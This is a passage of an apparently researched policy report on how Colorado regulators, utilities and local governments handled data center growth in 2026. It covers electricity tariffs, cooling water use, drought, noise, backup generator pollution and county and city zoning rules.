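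The parties first disagreed about who could see Xcel's information about its prospective customers. Xcel wanted to limit access to the commission, its staff and the consumer advocate. Google agreed because the data could reveal its plans to competitors. Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, replied that it could not judge the cost of serving a data center without knowing whether the center would be in the Denver area, where transmission capacity is limited.

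The commission mostly sided with the environmental group. Xcel may withhold customers' names, but parties that do not compete with those customers can see locations and demand forecasts if they sign nondisclosure agreements. A county that is not a party to the tariff case does not get this access, so its planners may know less about likely projects than the lawyers in the case do.

The commission wanted the evidentiary hearing finished by October 28. It scheduled public comment for August 25 and October 20, according to *PUC*, a hearing notice from the Colorado Coalition for Livable Climate. No ruling had appeared by early December, and S&P Global expected one in early 2027.

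Boulder County therefore wrote its permanent rules without knowing the final tariff, and Larimer County may do the same if its commissioners vote at their hearing on January 11. Denver has more time because its working group's recommendations are not due until May.

Xcel's Minnesota customers learned sooner who would pay. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved safeguards for very large customers on May 18, under a state law that requires those customers to pay the full costs they create. Colorado's failed Senate Bill 102 would have set a similar requirement. Without it, the Colorado commission must rely on its general authority over rates.

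### Clean energy and the off-grid gap

Xcel must cut its emissions by 80 percent by 2030. Jack Ihle, its vice president for data centers, said the company could do that and still serve data centers (Best, 2026, *Can data center developers help Xcel Energy drive down emissions?*). The proposed tariff includes an option for customers willing to support newer technologies such as geothermal power and long-duration energy storage.

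The commission has been more cautious. In its November 2025 order, it was persuaded that large customers without firm commitments could significantly increase greenhouse gas emissions. It has also allowed Unit 2 of the Comanche coal plant in Pueblo to run for another year. The extension suggests that Xcel has little spare capacity for rapid growth, but it does not show that data centers are keeping coal plants open, because RTO Insider links it to doubts about the plant's unreliable Unit 3.

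The 80 percent target applies to regulated utilities, so it would not cover a company that built a gas plant solely for its own off-grid data center. Howard Geller, who founded the Southwest Energy Efficiency Project, described this gap to The Colorado Sun. He expected such a company to look for cheap, remote land near a gas pipeline and perhaps buy water rights from a farmer or rancher.

Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico would run on fuel cells supplied with natural gas and emit 10 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Geller said this was more than Xcel may emit in all of Colorado.

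Oracle says staying off the grid will protect other customers from higher electricity prices. Energy Innovation, a policy think tank cited by CRES, disagrees because data centers with their own gas plants compete with everyone else for fuel. Natural gas generates 43 percent of US electricity, so higher gas prices raise power bills. One data center would probably have little effect on the national gas price, but CRES cites a BloombergNEF estimate that developers plan 100,000 MW of on-site gas generation nationwide.

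The closest Colorado example is Global AI, which plans to generate up to 90 percent of its own power if its Windsor site grows to 1,000 MW, according to CRES. The local cooperative's peak demand is 289 MW, so it could not supply a campus of that size without a huge expansion. If Global AI built its own gas plant, that plant would probably fall outside the utility target, even though the cooperative would still supply part of the power.

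An off-grid project would still need an air permit from the state and, typically, land use approval from the county. No utility regulator reviews how an off-grid project gets its power, so county zoning matters more for it than for a data center on Xcel's grid. Larimer County's draft rules would prohibit diesel generators and gas turbines as a primary source of power.

David Hurlbut, a transmission expert on CRES's policy committee, has proposed another way to close the gap. Data centers could ask the commission for permission to buy electricity without a utility, and the state would designate zones with good wind and solar resources where they could get it cheaply. Google announced a similar project in the Texas Panhandle in June, with more than 1,000 MW of wind, solar and batteries and a smaller share of gas. Colorado might have to change its law on utilities' exclusive territories to allow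 Hurlbut's proposal.

### What a local government can decide

Larimer County owns no power utility and sets no rates, and it tells residents that its regulations cannot address whether a data center would raise their bills. Its draft code would require at least 80 percent renewable power and could require a developer to submit a power feasibility study and documents from the utility. The county could then reject a project with no realistic source of electricity. But a developer could prove that it had enough power and still leave other customers with part of the cost if the utility gave it too generous a contract.

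In much of rural Colorado, a data center's contract terms depend on electric cooperatives. Larimer County says its local providers, including the Poudre Valley cooperative, generally charge large customers under special tariffs. Tri-State Generation and Transmission, which supplies power to member cooperatives, has proposed its own process for data centers and similar customers. Federal regulators, not the state commission, review that proposal.

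Longmont has more control because it owns its electric utility. The city council can decide what a large customer pays as well as where that customer may build. The council tied its size limit to the capacity of the regional grid.

A city that doesn't own a utility can still try to influence rates by joining a case at the commission. Denver told the commission that rapid growth from data centers could shift costs to existing customers and make the city's climate policies harder to carry out. Denver is the only party to the Xcel case with a data center moratorium.

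The commission can also overrule a county on power lines. Elbert County, southeast of Denver, denied Xcel land use permits for part of the Colorado Power Pathway, a 550-mile transmission project. On April 6 the commission authorized the line anyway and ordered Xcel to pay the county $2.5 million. So a county that refuses to host a data center may still have to accept a transmission line that helps supply one elsewhere.

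Some local governments want large customers and support lower rates to attract them. The city of Pueblo and Pueblo County backed a temporary discount that Black Hills offers to large businesses. A business must show that the discount was decisive in its choice to locate or expand there. The commission approved the discount with changes two days after the Elbert County decision, and added protections to keep other customers from paying the cost of serving these businesses.

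## Water: cooling, drought and what is measured

A data center's computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Evaporating water is usually the cooling method that uses the least electricity, so a local rule that saves water can increase the demand for power.

### How cooling trades water for power

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that cooling has two stages. In the first, air or a liquid carries heat from the computers to a heat exchanger without consuming water. The second releases the heat outdoors and may evaporate a great deal of water.

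The term "closed-loop cooling" often describes only the first stage of a data center's cooling. Han and colleagues mention a new data center whose closed-loop system recirculates the same water, but whose owner still secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in hot weather. Weld County required closed-loop cooling at Global AI's site, and Strata proposed it in Alamosa County, but that alone does not determine how much water either data center would evaporate.

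There are four main methods for the second stage. In an evaporative tower, some of the warm water from the building evaporates and cools the rest. An air-cooled chiller uses a compressor and fans, like a home air conditioner, instead of evaporating water. Outside-air cooling draws in cold, dry air when the weather allows. The fourth method pipes liquid to the computers and cools it with outdoor air, spraying water only when the air is too warm.

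Engineers compare these methods with two ratios. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use, so a perfect score is 1.0. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the liters of water consumed on site per kilowatt-hour the computers use. The table gives the ratings that Vilonen and colleagues drew from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimates.

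| Cooling method | PUE | WUE |
|---|---|---|
| Chillers with evaporative towers | Moderate | High |
| Air-cooled chillers | High | Zero |
| Outside air | Moderate | Zero |
| Liquid cooling with occasional spraying | Low | Low |

Suppose a data center's computers draw 9 MW on average, half the capacity of the first building on CoreSite's north Denver campus. With evaporative cooling and a PUE of 1.2, the whole building would draw 10.8 MW. If air cooling raised the PUE to 1.5, it would draw 13.5 MW. The extra 2.7 MW equals the average use of about 2,850 Colorado homes. The air-cooled building would still have a perfect WUE, so it would pass a rule that limited only WUE.

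The actual energy penalty for avoiding evaporative cooling is often smaller. Han and colleagues report that a Nevada data center relying mainly on non-evaporative cooling had an annual PUE 6.4 to 10.2 percent higher than that of the same company's evaporative one. The gap grows on hot afternoons, when the grid is also under the most strain, but estimates of its size conflict. According to company disclosures cited by Han and colleagues, evaporative cooling saves 25 to 35 percent of electricity, while *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) applies the same range to cooling power alone. If cooling used a fifth of a building's electricity, cutting cooling power by 25 to 35 percent would save only 5 to 7 percent of the total.

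Aurora does not permit new facilities that would rely on evaporative cooling, Shonnie Cline, deputy director of Aurora Water, told Cole for *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules For Data Center Water*. The city allowed the QTS campus because it uses another cooling method. If the Nevada energy penalty applied to the 177 MW QTS site, avoiding evaporation would take roughly 11 to 16 MW of extra power, nearly as much as the computers in CoreSite's first building can draw. Xcel, which is short of generating capacity, would have to supply that power.

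Newer equipment may ease the trade-off. Liquid-cooled AI computers can tolerate warmer coolant, and *Estimating data center water use* (2026) suggests that this could make dry cooling efficient in many places. A federal laboratory in Golden, in Jefferson County, tested a hybrid system for 24 months and cut its WUE from 1.27 to 0.70 without using more energy. The Federation of American Scientists reports that two Colorado Springs projects, Novva and Project Taurus, are aiming for a WUE of zero.

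### CoreSite's 805,000 gallons

In February, CoreSite said its north Denver campus could use up to 805,000 gallons of water a day. Vilonen and colleagues equated this with the indoor use of 16,100 Denver residents, at 50 gallons a day each. The Colorado Sun (2026) put a single-family home's use at about 200 gallons a day, so the campus's maximum would equal the use of about 4,000 homes.

Both comparisons describe three buildings at full load. CoreSite's *Community Questions* puts the first building's maximum water use at 230,000 gallons a day and says the company doesn't expect to build the other two before 2030. Denver's one-year moratorium has therefore probably not delayed those two yet. The table shows the annual total for each daily figure if it applied all year.

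| Figure | Gallons a day | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three buildings, maximum | 805,000 | 902 |
| First building, Denver Water's estimate | 235,000 | 263 |
| First building, CoreSite's maximum | 230,000 | 258 |
| First building, CoreSite's average | 115,000 | 129 |
| Highest of 14 data centers in Denver and Aurora | 35,700 | 40 |
| Other Denver Water data centers, typical | 10,000 | 11 |

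The figure of 902 acre-feet a year is a maximum that assumes every customer's computers are running at capacity, so the campus would use less. CoreSite says its data centers average about half of the power and water they are designed for. Its later figure of 115,000 gallons is exactly half of 230,000, so CoreSite seems to have applied that rule of thumb rather than made a separate forecast.

Hot weather also raises a data center's peak water use well above its average. Han and colleagues estimate that a Phoenix data center with cooling towers used at least 2.2 times as much water on its peak day as on an average day. If CoreSite's 230,000 gallons is for a full building on its hottest day, a half-full one might average closer to 50,000 gallons a day over a year. The difference is even larger for systems that spray water only in hot weather. One project planned in Wisconsin would average about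 23,000 gallons a day but has requested 700,000 for peak use.

Denver Water needs the maximum to size pipes and treatment plants, and the average to judge the effect on its reservoirs.

Even CoreSite's average water use would be high for the area. McHugh (2025), in *Research Corner*, cited Denver Post figures of 1 to 40 acre-feet a year for 14 data centers in Denver and Aurora. CoreSite's average is more than three times the top of that range, but it is a projection because the company did not expect the building to start operating until late 2026.

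Vilonen and colleagues could not tell whether the data center would use drinking water. Denver Water spokesperson Todd Hartman later told Cole that CoreSite had declined to pay to extend recycled-water service to the site, so the building will draw on the drinking water supply. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, found that 76 percent of the water taken by 65 large data centers was drinking water.

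Hartman did not know how much of CoreSite's water would evaporate. CoreSite now puts the share at about 75 percent, close to the 74 percent that Cooley and Shimabuku found at a typical site. The company adds that this water returns as precipitation, but it may fall far from Denver's reservoirs.

Evaporation also weakens the comparison with 16,100 residents. Homes send most of their indoor water to a treatment plant, which returns it to a river. Han and colleagues estimate that homes consume 5 to 15 percent. At 10 percent, those residents would consume about 80,000 gallons a day, while the full campus at its maximum would evaporate about 600,000.

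CoreSite offers a different comparison, to a Palisade peach grower who uses about 288,000 gallons a day for irrigation. But farms generally irrigate with untreated water, so the comparison is of little use for judging the demand on Denver's treatment plants.

### The drought

Denver Water serves 1.5 million people and depends on mountain snow. Colorado had its lowest snowpack and warmest water year on record in 2026, according to a Colorado State University report described in *2026 Water Year report highlights record-setting heat, dry conditions across Colorado* (Lenz, 2026). On March 25, Denver Water declared a Stage 1 drought and imposed its first mandatory watering restrictions since 2013.

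Denver Water wanted customers to cut their use by 20 percent, but by July they had cut it by about 2 percent, according to Booth (2026) in *Denver Water's 1.5 million customers are falling way short of drought-cutting goals*. In late August, the utility's reservoirs were 72 percent full, compared with a median of 94 percent for that time of year, according to Best (2026) in *Lawn Watering Ends in Denver on October 1*. Denver Water ended lawn watering on October 1 and warned that storage could drop to 60 percent before the 2027 snowmelt. By early December, precipitation since the start of the water year was well above normal across much of the Four Corners states, but not in north-central Colorado, according to Coyote Gulch's *#Drought news December 3, 2026* (2026).

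Data centers did not cause the shortage. The Colorado Sun reported that they use less than 1 percent of the 180 million gallons Denver Water supplies each day. Based on the company's figure for average water use, CoreSite's first building would use about another 0.06 percent.

Will Toor, director of the Colorado Energy Office, considers water a much smaller constraint than electricity. In The Gazette's *Tapped*, he cited modeling by the environmental group Western Resource Advocates that in ten years, Colorado data centers might use about 6,000 acre-feet of water a year for cooling. That would be 0.1 percent of the roughly 6 million acre-feet the state consumes each year. He acknowledged that a badly sited data center could still strain a local supply.

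Resident Jane Ard Smith gave a legislative committee a far higher figure for Colorado Springs in March. She said ten data center inquiries to the city's utility sought a combined 66,000 to 117,000 acre-feet a year. The utility has access to about 95,000. None of those projects has been built, and developers often approach several utilities at once, so Toor's estimate is probably a better guide to the state as a whole. Still, the inquiries show that one very large project could overwhelm a local system.

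Jefferson County's commissioners gave water supply as one reason for their pause. In Archuleta County, Veronica Medina said, "Colorado is in a fight for its life for water." Medina thought the county's water situation would not support a data center, but whether that is true depends on the cooling method. An air-cooled data center might need little water but would use more power, and Medina thought the county also lacked the infrastructure to provide that power. Medina acknowledged that the technology could change.

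A data center's water use is harder to cut in a drought than a lawn's. Homeowners can let grass go brown for a season, but a data center that uses evaporative cooling needs the most water on the hottest days. Denver Water gives large new customers a water budget and charges a penalty if they exceed it, but according to Cole it sets no hard limit.

Bart Miller of Western Resource Advocates told The Colorado Sun that agriculture would suffer most from growth in other water uses. Where existing rights already claim all of a river's water, a data center company may have to buy irrigation rights, leaving the farmland dry.

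### Water used by power plants

Coal, gas and nuclear plants use water for cooling, so a data center also consumes water indirectly through its electricity. Vilonen and colleagues put US data centers' on-site water consumption in 2023 at 66 billion liters. They converted this to more than 500,000 acre-feet, but the correct figure is about 53,500 acre-feet.

The data centers' indirect water use was about 12 times their on-site use, but the memo's mistaken acre-foot figure makes the two look similar. Power plants consumed nearly 800 billion liters, or about 650,000 acre-feet, to supply the data centers. Other studies cited by Cooley and Shimabuku found ratios as low as 2.4 to 1. The Colorado Sun reported a forecast that data centers' on-site water use in Colorado and four other Western states would grow by 21,600 acre-feet by 2035, or by more than 89,700 with power plants included.

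The amount of water used to generate electricity depends heavily on the source. *Dispelling Myths* (Miller, 2026) gives 800 gallons per megawatt-hour for coal and 300 for natural gas, while wind and solar need almost none. The evaporatively cooled building in the earlier example would use 259 megawatt-hours a day. Generating that electricity would consume about 207,000 gallons of water if it all came from coal and 78,000 if it all came from gas. The building would evaporate about 86,000 gallons a day on site, based on CoreSite's average.

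Air cooling would still save water overall in that example. At a PUE of 1.5, generating the extra electricity from coal would consume about 52,000 gallons of water a day, less than the 86,000 saved on site. At a PUE of 2.0, it would consume 138,000 gallons, more than the amount saved. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) similarly found dry cooling most attractive when the PUE stays at or below about 1.5.

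However, water saved in one place does not replace water used in another, because power plants mostly use water that is not drinkable and may be in a different river basin from the data center. Aurora's rule protects the city's supply even if some water use moves elsewhere.

### What operators do not have to report

No Colorado law requires data centers to report their water use. Denver Water can meter what it delivers to a site, but the meter does not show how much evaporates. Published annual averages also do not show demand on peak days, which determines how large a water system must be.

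Reporting water use can change a local debate. Anderson and Stellato's *Thirst for Data* describes The Dalles, Oregon, where newly public reports showed that Google's data centers consumed about 550 million gallons in 2025, nearly 40 percent of the city's consumptive use.

Senate Bill 26-102 would have required new data centers above 30 MW to report their annual water and energy use to the state health department by June 2028. CoreSite's first building would probably have been exempt, because its computers can draw 18 MW and the campus's three buildings average about 22 MW each. The full campus, which CoreSite puts at 66 MW, would have exceeded the bill's separate 60 MW threshold for groups of data centers. The state's Department of Natural Resources wanted the bill to also hold operators accountable for reducing their water use.

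Denver Water monitored the bill but took no position. In *Colorado killed its only data center water bills*, Hartman told Cole that the utility considered reporting a positive step but approached statewide policy on local matters "with great caution." He also noted that parts of the bill had nothing to do with water. That explains why the utility did not endorse the whole bill, but it is a weaker reason to stay neutral on the reporting requirement, which would not have controlled whom Denver Water served or what it charged.

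The Federation of American Scientists has proposed stricter reporting for new and existing data centers of 10 MW or more. Operators would report each month how much water they used and how much they discharged, so the state could estimate how much they consumed. They would also report average and peak electricity use. Fines could reach $10,000 per violation. An operator that repeatedly failed to report and then ignored the state's inquiries for 90 days could lose eligibility for future grid connections.

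The state would publish the data within 60 days, combining or anonymizing figures where necessary to protect trade secrets. Combining them by county could make the data much less useful in Denver, where a single total for dozens of data centers would not reveal CoreSite's use. Monthly totals would also not show how much water was used on the hottest day. Han and colleagues recommend reporting peak water use, which would let a utility determine whether its pipes and treatment plants could meet the demand.

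## Zoning, noise and air: the rules written so far

Before 2026, most Colorado land use codes did not mention data centers, so planners had no clear answer when developers asked where they could build one. Logan, Boulder and Weld counties have since adopted rules, Longmont has set a size limit, and Larimer County has published draft rules. The rules vary widely. Boulder County forbids any data center whose computers draw more than 50 kW, while Weld County sets no limit on electricity demand.

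### Codes that did not mention data centers

When a land use code does not list a proposed use, planners can refuse it or decide that it resembles a listed one. Denver's planners classed CoreSite's first building with warehouses. In Colorado Springs, the planning department decided that existing zoning allowed Project Taurus, which would occupy a former Intel chip factory that later housed a Bitcoin mining operation. Staff therefore approved it without a vote by elected officials. Opponents appealed, and the city's Planning Commission upheld the approval 6 to 2, according to Colorado Times Recorder's *CO Springs Planning Commissioners reject activists' attempt to stop data center*.

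Weld County's code had rules for warehouses, outdoor storage and oil and gas services but none for data centers, according to Weld County (2026). Boulder County planners had no list of zones where a data center could go and no maximum size for one.

The code in Loveland, a city in Larimer County, is more permissive. It does not define data centers, but city staff say it allows every type by right in six zones, with no public outreach or hearing. The NoCo Herald's *Loveland staff propose public hearings for larger data centers* (2026) reports that on September 15 the council suspended applications for certain data centers for up to a year. The city had no application at the time, but staff would have had little basis for refusing one filed before the suspension.

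### What a code can require

Local governments choose which zones to open to data centers and who decides on each application. In Weld County, staff handle a site plan review by checking the project against written standards. A use by special review requires public hearings before the planning commission and the county commissioners, Yellow Scene reports. Developers generally prefer the staff review because they can predict the result. Special review lets neighbors speak and officials judge whether a project suits its location.

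The size limits use different measures. Boulder County counts only the power the computers draw, Larimer County's draft uses the whole facility's peak demand, and Longmont's limit depends partly on the size of the regional grid.

A setback is a minimum distance between a data center and homes or other protected places. A 1,000-foot setback from one isolated house would rule out about 72 acres for data centers, and a 1,500-foot setback would rule out about 162 acres.

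Counties can also ask for proof that a project has power and water, such as a "will serve" letter, in which a utility states that it will supply the site. Requiring the letter helps planners reject speculative projects.

### Noise

Data centers' cooling equipment and fans run day and night, and people can sometimes hear the hum from hundreds of feet away, News From The States reports. The main measurements available to Colorado officials come from northern Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers. Vilonen and colleagues cite a study there that found that afternoon noise averaged 28.0 decibels in neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels in those two miles away.

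Because decibels are a logarithmic scale, the 5.7-decibel difference means that the nearer neighborhoods had almost four times as much sound energy, which people would hear as roughly one and a half times as loud. Both levels are about as quiet as a whisper, and the researchers noted that noise at this volume does not damage hearing. They were more concerned that a constant low-frequency hum might affect people's well-being. Residents near the data centers have filed noise complaints with one of the local counties.

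The study compared different neighborhoods, not the same neighborhood before and after a data center opened, so traffic and other industry could account for some of the gap. An average could also hide louder periods, such as generator tests. The finding is good evidence that noise near data centers can be higher, but a planner could not use it to predict the noise from a particular building in Colorado.

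Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which discount low frequencies because human ears are less sensitive to them. C-weighted decibels, or dB(C), count low frequencies almost fully. A 100-hertz hum at 65 decibels would register as about 46 dB(A) but about 65 dB(C). A data center could therefore meet an A-weighted limit and still produce a hum that bothers people indoors.

Weld County's *Ordinance #2026-01* (2026) addresses low-frequency noise by adding a limit of 65 dB(C) at any point on the property boundary to the county's existing dB(A) limits. Larimer County's draft also covers both high and low frequencies. Weld's limit applies to the total noise level, not the increase over existing noise, so a data center in quiet countryside could comply and still be much louder than anything its neighbors were used to. An increase as small as the one in Virginia would probably leave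 the total well below the limit.

### Backup generators and air pollution

Data centers usually have diesel generators to keep their computers running when the grid fails. The generators emit pollutants including fine particles and nitrogen oxides, and long-term exposure to polluted air raises the rates of respiratory disease, heart disease and premature death. A neighborhood's exposure depends on the number of generators, how clean they are, how often they run and which way the wind blows.

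The US Environmental Protection Agency determined in 2025 that data centers may run their backup generators for up to 50 hours a year in non-emergency conditions, under a financial arrangement with another party, as well as for tests and outages. Although 50 hours is a small part of the year, the timing could matter because a utility would be most likely to want the help on hot afternoons, when ground-level ozone tends to be at its worst.

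The best-known health figures come from modeling by researchers at the University of California, Riverside and Caltech. Vilonen and colleagues report that these researchers estimated pollution from US data centers could cause about 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms and 1,300 premature deaths. The researchers also projected that the public health cost would exceed $20 billion a year by 2028, and that the burden per household would be up to 200 times higher in some disadvantaged communities than in less affected ones.

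Models like this start with an estimate of emissions, calculate where the pollution travels, and apply results from earlier health studies to the people who live there. The figure of 1,300 deaths is therefore an estimate, not a count of deaths traced to data centers. Such estimates are useful for judging the size of the national problem and who bears most of it, but much less useful for judging one building, partly because they cover emissions over the whole life cycle, not just those from generators on site. To work out how CoreSite's generators would affect Elyria-Swansea, Denver would need data on those generators and measurements of the local air.

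The memo says that long-term health outcomes near data centers need more research. Some precautions make sense before that research is done. The researchers it cites suggest replacing diesel generators with batteries or fuel cells, requiring operators to report their pollution, and building in less populated areas.

### Four test projects

The table shows how the rules would apply to four data centers of different sizes, assuming that the sizes are peak demand and that each site is in a suitable zone and far enough from homes. Larimer County's rules are still a draft, and Loveland's are a staff proposal.

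| Place | 40 kW | 5 MW | 20 MW | 80 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boulder County | Special review | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Larimer County (draft) | Only alongside another main use | Administrative special review | Special review | Forbidden |
| Weld County | Staff or special review, by zone | Staff or special review, by zone | Staff or special review, by zone | Same, but generators may need separate approval |
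| Longmont | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Probably forbidden |
| Loveland (proposal) | By right | By right, unless it uses industrial cooling | Council approval | Council approval |

The table omits Logan County and Colorado Springs. Colorado Springs has published standards without numerical limits, and Logan County's rules matter mainly because other counties may copy them.

### Logan County's early rules

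In February, Logan County replaced its moratorium with Resolution 2026-5. *Logan County residents, commissioners debate infrastructure additions* (Hershberger, 2026) reports that the commissioners approved zoning regulations for data storage, battery facilities and solar sites. The original moratorium also covered wind projects, but what happened to that part is unconfirmed, according to the inventory *Colorado Moratoria*.

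The resolution may matter well beyond Logan County because Colorado Counties, Inc.'s *Sample Regulations by County* offers Logan's rules as its only example for data centers. The association's members have this sample, which one rural county wrote in a few months, instead of the state model codes that Senate Bill 102 would have provided. The sample may suit other plains counties better than suburban ones.

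### Boulder County's 50 kW limit

Boulder County's planners drafted two versions of their rules, both with a 75 kW limit on IT load. The first made data centers up to that size an industrial use that needed special review. The second put the limit into the county's definitions of data centers and general industrial uses. The planning commission held a hearing on October 21, and on November 10 the county commissioners adopted rules that follow the first version's structure but lower the limit to 50 kW.

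A data center within the limit is allowed only in the Light Industrial or General Industrial zone. It also needs a Limited Impact Special Review, so even a tiny one does not get automatic approval.

Boulder County's commissioners had been interested in prohibiting data centers altogether, and the final rules nearly do so. They set a limit of 50 kW, while Larimer County's draft puts anything below 1 MW in its smallest category. Boulder County therefore has little need for detailed standards on noise or generators, because the projects that would raise those problems cannot apply. The limit also excludes mid-sized data centers that might have met strict standards.

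### Larimer County's draft

Larimer County chose a higher limit and many more conditions. Its draft forbids data centers with a peak demand of 30 MW or more, and the county took that number from Senate Bill 102. (Larimer County describes 30 MW as the maximum, whereas The NoCo Herald's *Larimer County draft rules would ban data centers of 30 megawatts* (2026) reports that a data center of exactly 30 MW would be too large. A developer can avoid the question by building slightly smaller.)

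The draft defines three sizes of data center below the limit. A micro or edge data center uses less than 1 MW and could go in several urban zones, but only as an accessory to another main use. Small data centers (1 to 10 MW) and large ones (10 to 30 MW) would have to be in light or heavy industrial zones. An owner with land in another zone would first need a rezoning, which the county expects to take at least a year. In the Estes Valley, next to Rocky Mountain National Park, the draft would allow only accessory micro data centers.

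The draft keeps data centers out of 100-year floodplains and at least 1,000 feet from homes, schools, hospitals, parks, trails and conservation land. It protects disproportionately impacted communities in the same way, starting with state designations. If sound spread evenly from one point, it would be about 14 decibels quieter at 1,000 feet than at 200 feet, the distance in the Virginia study. Sound from a large building with fans along its whole length would not follow this pattern exactly, so the draft also requires an engineer to measure noise before and after construction. Noise limits would be stricter near homes and sensitive habitats.

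Backup generators would have to be the lowest-emitting kind available and could run only for emergencies and maintenance. That would rule out the hours of paid, non-emergency use that federal policy permits. Developers would also have to submit an air quality plan that addresses the project's cumulative effect on ozone.

The draft forbids evaporative cooling and also sets a water usage effectiveness limit of 0.8. If that limit is in liters per kilowatt-hour, the usual unit, a data center whose computers draw 30 MW around the clock could use up to about 152,000 gallons a day. It should need far less without evaporative cooling, so the ban is the stricter rule. The county also wrongly tells residents on its web page that a higher ratio is more efficient. If the final code repeated that mistake, a developer could argue that 0.8 was a minimum.

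It is also unclear how the requirement for 80 percent renewable power would apply to a data center that buys from a utility. Staff told the commissioners that the data center would be subject to that utility's mix of power sources. If less than 80 percent of that mix were renewable, the data center might have to buy more renewable power, or might be unable to build. A data center that did not use a public utility could generate its own power or sign purchase agreements, and verify the renewable share with certificates.

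*Larimer County tackling data center rules by listening to the public* (Booth and Lenz, 2026) describes the draft as less specific than others on technical matters, so that developers can choose their methods as the technology changes. This is only partly true, because the draft sets fixed numbers for power, water and distance. Much of the flexibility is in the application process, where the county's community development director could set the list of required studies outside the code and update it without another vote by the commissioners.

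The county also plans to revisit the rules if new research appears or if it verifies repeated complaints about a data center that complies with them. Revised rules might not apply to an existing data center, because its owner could claim a vested right to operate under the earlier ones.

Commissioner Jody Shadduck-McNally opposed adding data centers to the county's 1041 process. That permit system, named after a 1974 state bill, lets counties regulate certain major projects. Staff also preferred to rely on local review. The draft would still let the county require a 1041 permit for large power plants or transmission lines that serve a data center.

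Many residents wanted stricter rules. In a county survey, 94 percent of 6,677 respondents said they would not support a data center in Larimer County. People chose whether to take part, so the figure probably overstates opposition, but the error would have to be very large for a majority to be in favor. The county decided against a complete ban because small data centers support services such as emergency dispatch, cellular networks and telehealth.

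In early December the rules were still a draft. Public comment closed on November 24, and staff planned to publish a revised version on December 9. The planning commission will hold a hearing on December 16 and the county commissioners on January 11, about six weeks before the moratorium expires.

### Weld County's rules without a pause

Weld County wrote its rules while still accepting applications. An early draft would have let staff approve data centers in every industrial zone and allowed them on agricultural land with special review. After residents raised concerns about noise, water and neighboring land, the commissioners barred data centers from agricultural land and required special review in the light industrial zone (I-1). The heavier industrial zones (I-2 and I-3) require only a site plan review.

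Wilson's August report described Weld's code as allowing smaller data centers, but the adopted definition covers a building "with no limitation on its peak electrical load." The definition's 50 MW limit applies to the backup power systems that count as part of a data center. Whether a project needs special review depends on its zone, not its size.

The 50 MW backup limit could still affect very large projects. A data center with more than roughly 50 MW of demand might need separate approval to back up all of it, though a developer could avoid this by backing up only part of the load. The first phase of Global AI's project, at 27.5 MW, is below that level, but the 1,000 MW the company eventually wants is above it.

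Applicants need a will-serve letter from their electricity provider and evidence of a water supply that meets state law. The county may also require a noise mitigation plan as part of a special review. The ordinance has no equivalent of Larimer's renewable power requirement or 1,000-foot setback.

A developer could propose a 100 MW data center in Weld County's I-3 zone and have staff review it, but the same project would be illegal in neighboring Larimer County. Larimer's rules also would not reduce noise or exhaust from a data center just across the border in Weld.

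### Longmont's real limit

Longmont's council voted 6 to 1 in June to limit the size of data centers. Council member Matthew Popkin had initially proposed a ban on data centers of 100 MW or more, according to Denver7's *Longmont considers ban on hyperscale data centers*. Bryan reported that the adopted version caps a data center at 100 MW or 5 percent of the region's grid capacity, whichever is lower.

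The two limits, 100 MW and 5 percent of the region's capacity, are equal only if the region has 2,000 MW. Longmont gets its power through the Platte River Power Authority, which it owns with Fort Collins, Loveland and Estes Park. KUNC's *Why Longmont leaders said no to massive data centers in town* (2026) put 5 percent at about 70 MW, which implies a total of about 1,400 MW. At that total, the cap is about 70 MW and the 100 MW limit has no effect. The finished CoreSite campus in Denver, at 65 to 75 MW, would be close to that cap.

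KUNC described the 1,400 MW total as the city's available power, but that is far too much for a city of about 100,000 people, so it is probably the capacity of the shared system. If so, the cap would rise by 5 MW for every 100 MW the region added, up to a maximum of 100 MW. The cap would also depend on how "capacity" is defined, because a wind or solar farm's maximum output is much higher than the amount a utility can count on at any given moment.

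Hoodline's *Longmont Pulls Plug On Mega Data Centers* (2026) gives both the two-part cap and a definition of hyperscale that starts at 100 MW. Under that definition alone, an 80 MW data center would be legal. The two-part cap is more likely to be right, since Bryan reported it from the meeting and KUNC's 70 MW figure makes sense only with the 5 percent rule.

No developer had proposed a large project, but Popkin wanted the city to set its terms before one did. Diane Crist, who cast the only vote against the ordinance, called it "half-baked" and wanted more information about the resources data centers use. Her objection has some merit, because a size limit doesn't limit noise or water use at smaller data centers. The council also directed staff to write standards for smaller data centers, covering energy efficiency, water, cooling, noise and lighting.

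### Colorado Springs and Loveland

Colorado Springs issued six standards for data centers in August, three weeks after the Planning Commission heard the appeal over Project Taurus. KRDO's *Colorado Springs releases standards for data center development* lists protections for utility customers, water, neighborhoods and public participation, plus compliance with city development rules and a lasting benefit to the community. The city promised that data centers would "not be approved by default."

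Without numbers, those standards are hard to enforce consistently. A developer has to reduce noise, but neither the developer nor the neighbors can tell what level would break the rules. The city may order an independent study when the effects are uncertain, which would help, but officials would still have to decide how much noise is acceptable. The promise about default approval is also hard to reconcile with the planning department's decision that existing zoning already allowed Taurus.

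The city's firmest requirements came earlier and apply to electricity. In October 2025 the council approved new terms for utility customers that use more than 10 MW. These customers must sign a 10-year contract, provide collateral and pay for all the infrastructure needed to serve them, according to CPR News' *Colorado Springs Utilities 2026 plan adds requirements for large load power users* (2025). The terms would apply to Taurus whatever the status of the August standards.

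Loveland also owns its electric utility, and its staff propose combining zoning rules with utility terms. Data centers above 10 MW, and smaller ones with industrial cooling, would need a neighborhood meeting, a planning commission hearing and the council's approval. Large users would pay for the maximum capacity they reserved even if they did not use it. Council members disagree about whether to ban hyperscale data centers, and one wanted more information before ruling out a potentially beneficial colocation project. The council will discuss the utility proposals on December 8 and continue its work in 2027.

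Aurora's council rejected an emergency ban 6 to 5 in August, according to The Center Square's *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers*. The city will finish its rules under the November moratorium.

### Denver and Jefferson County

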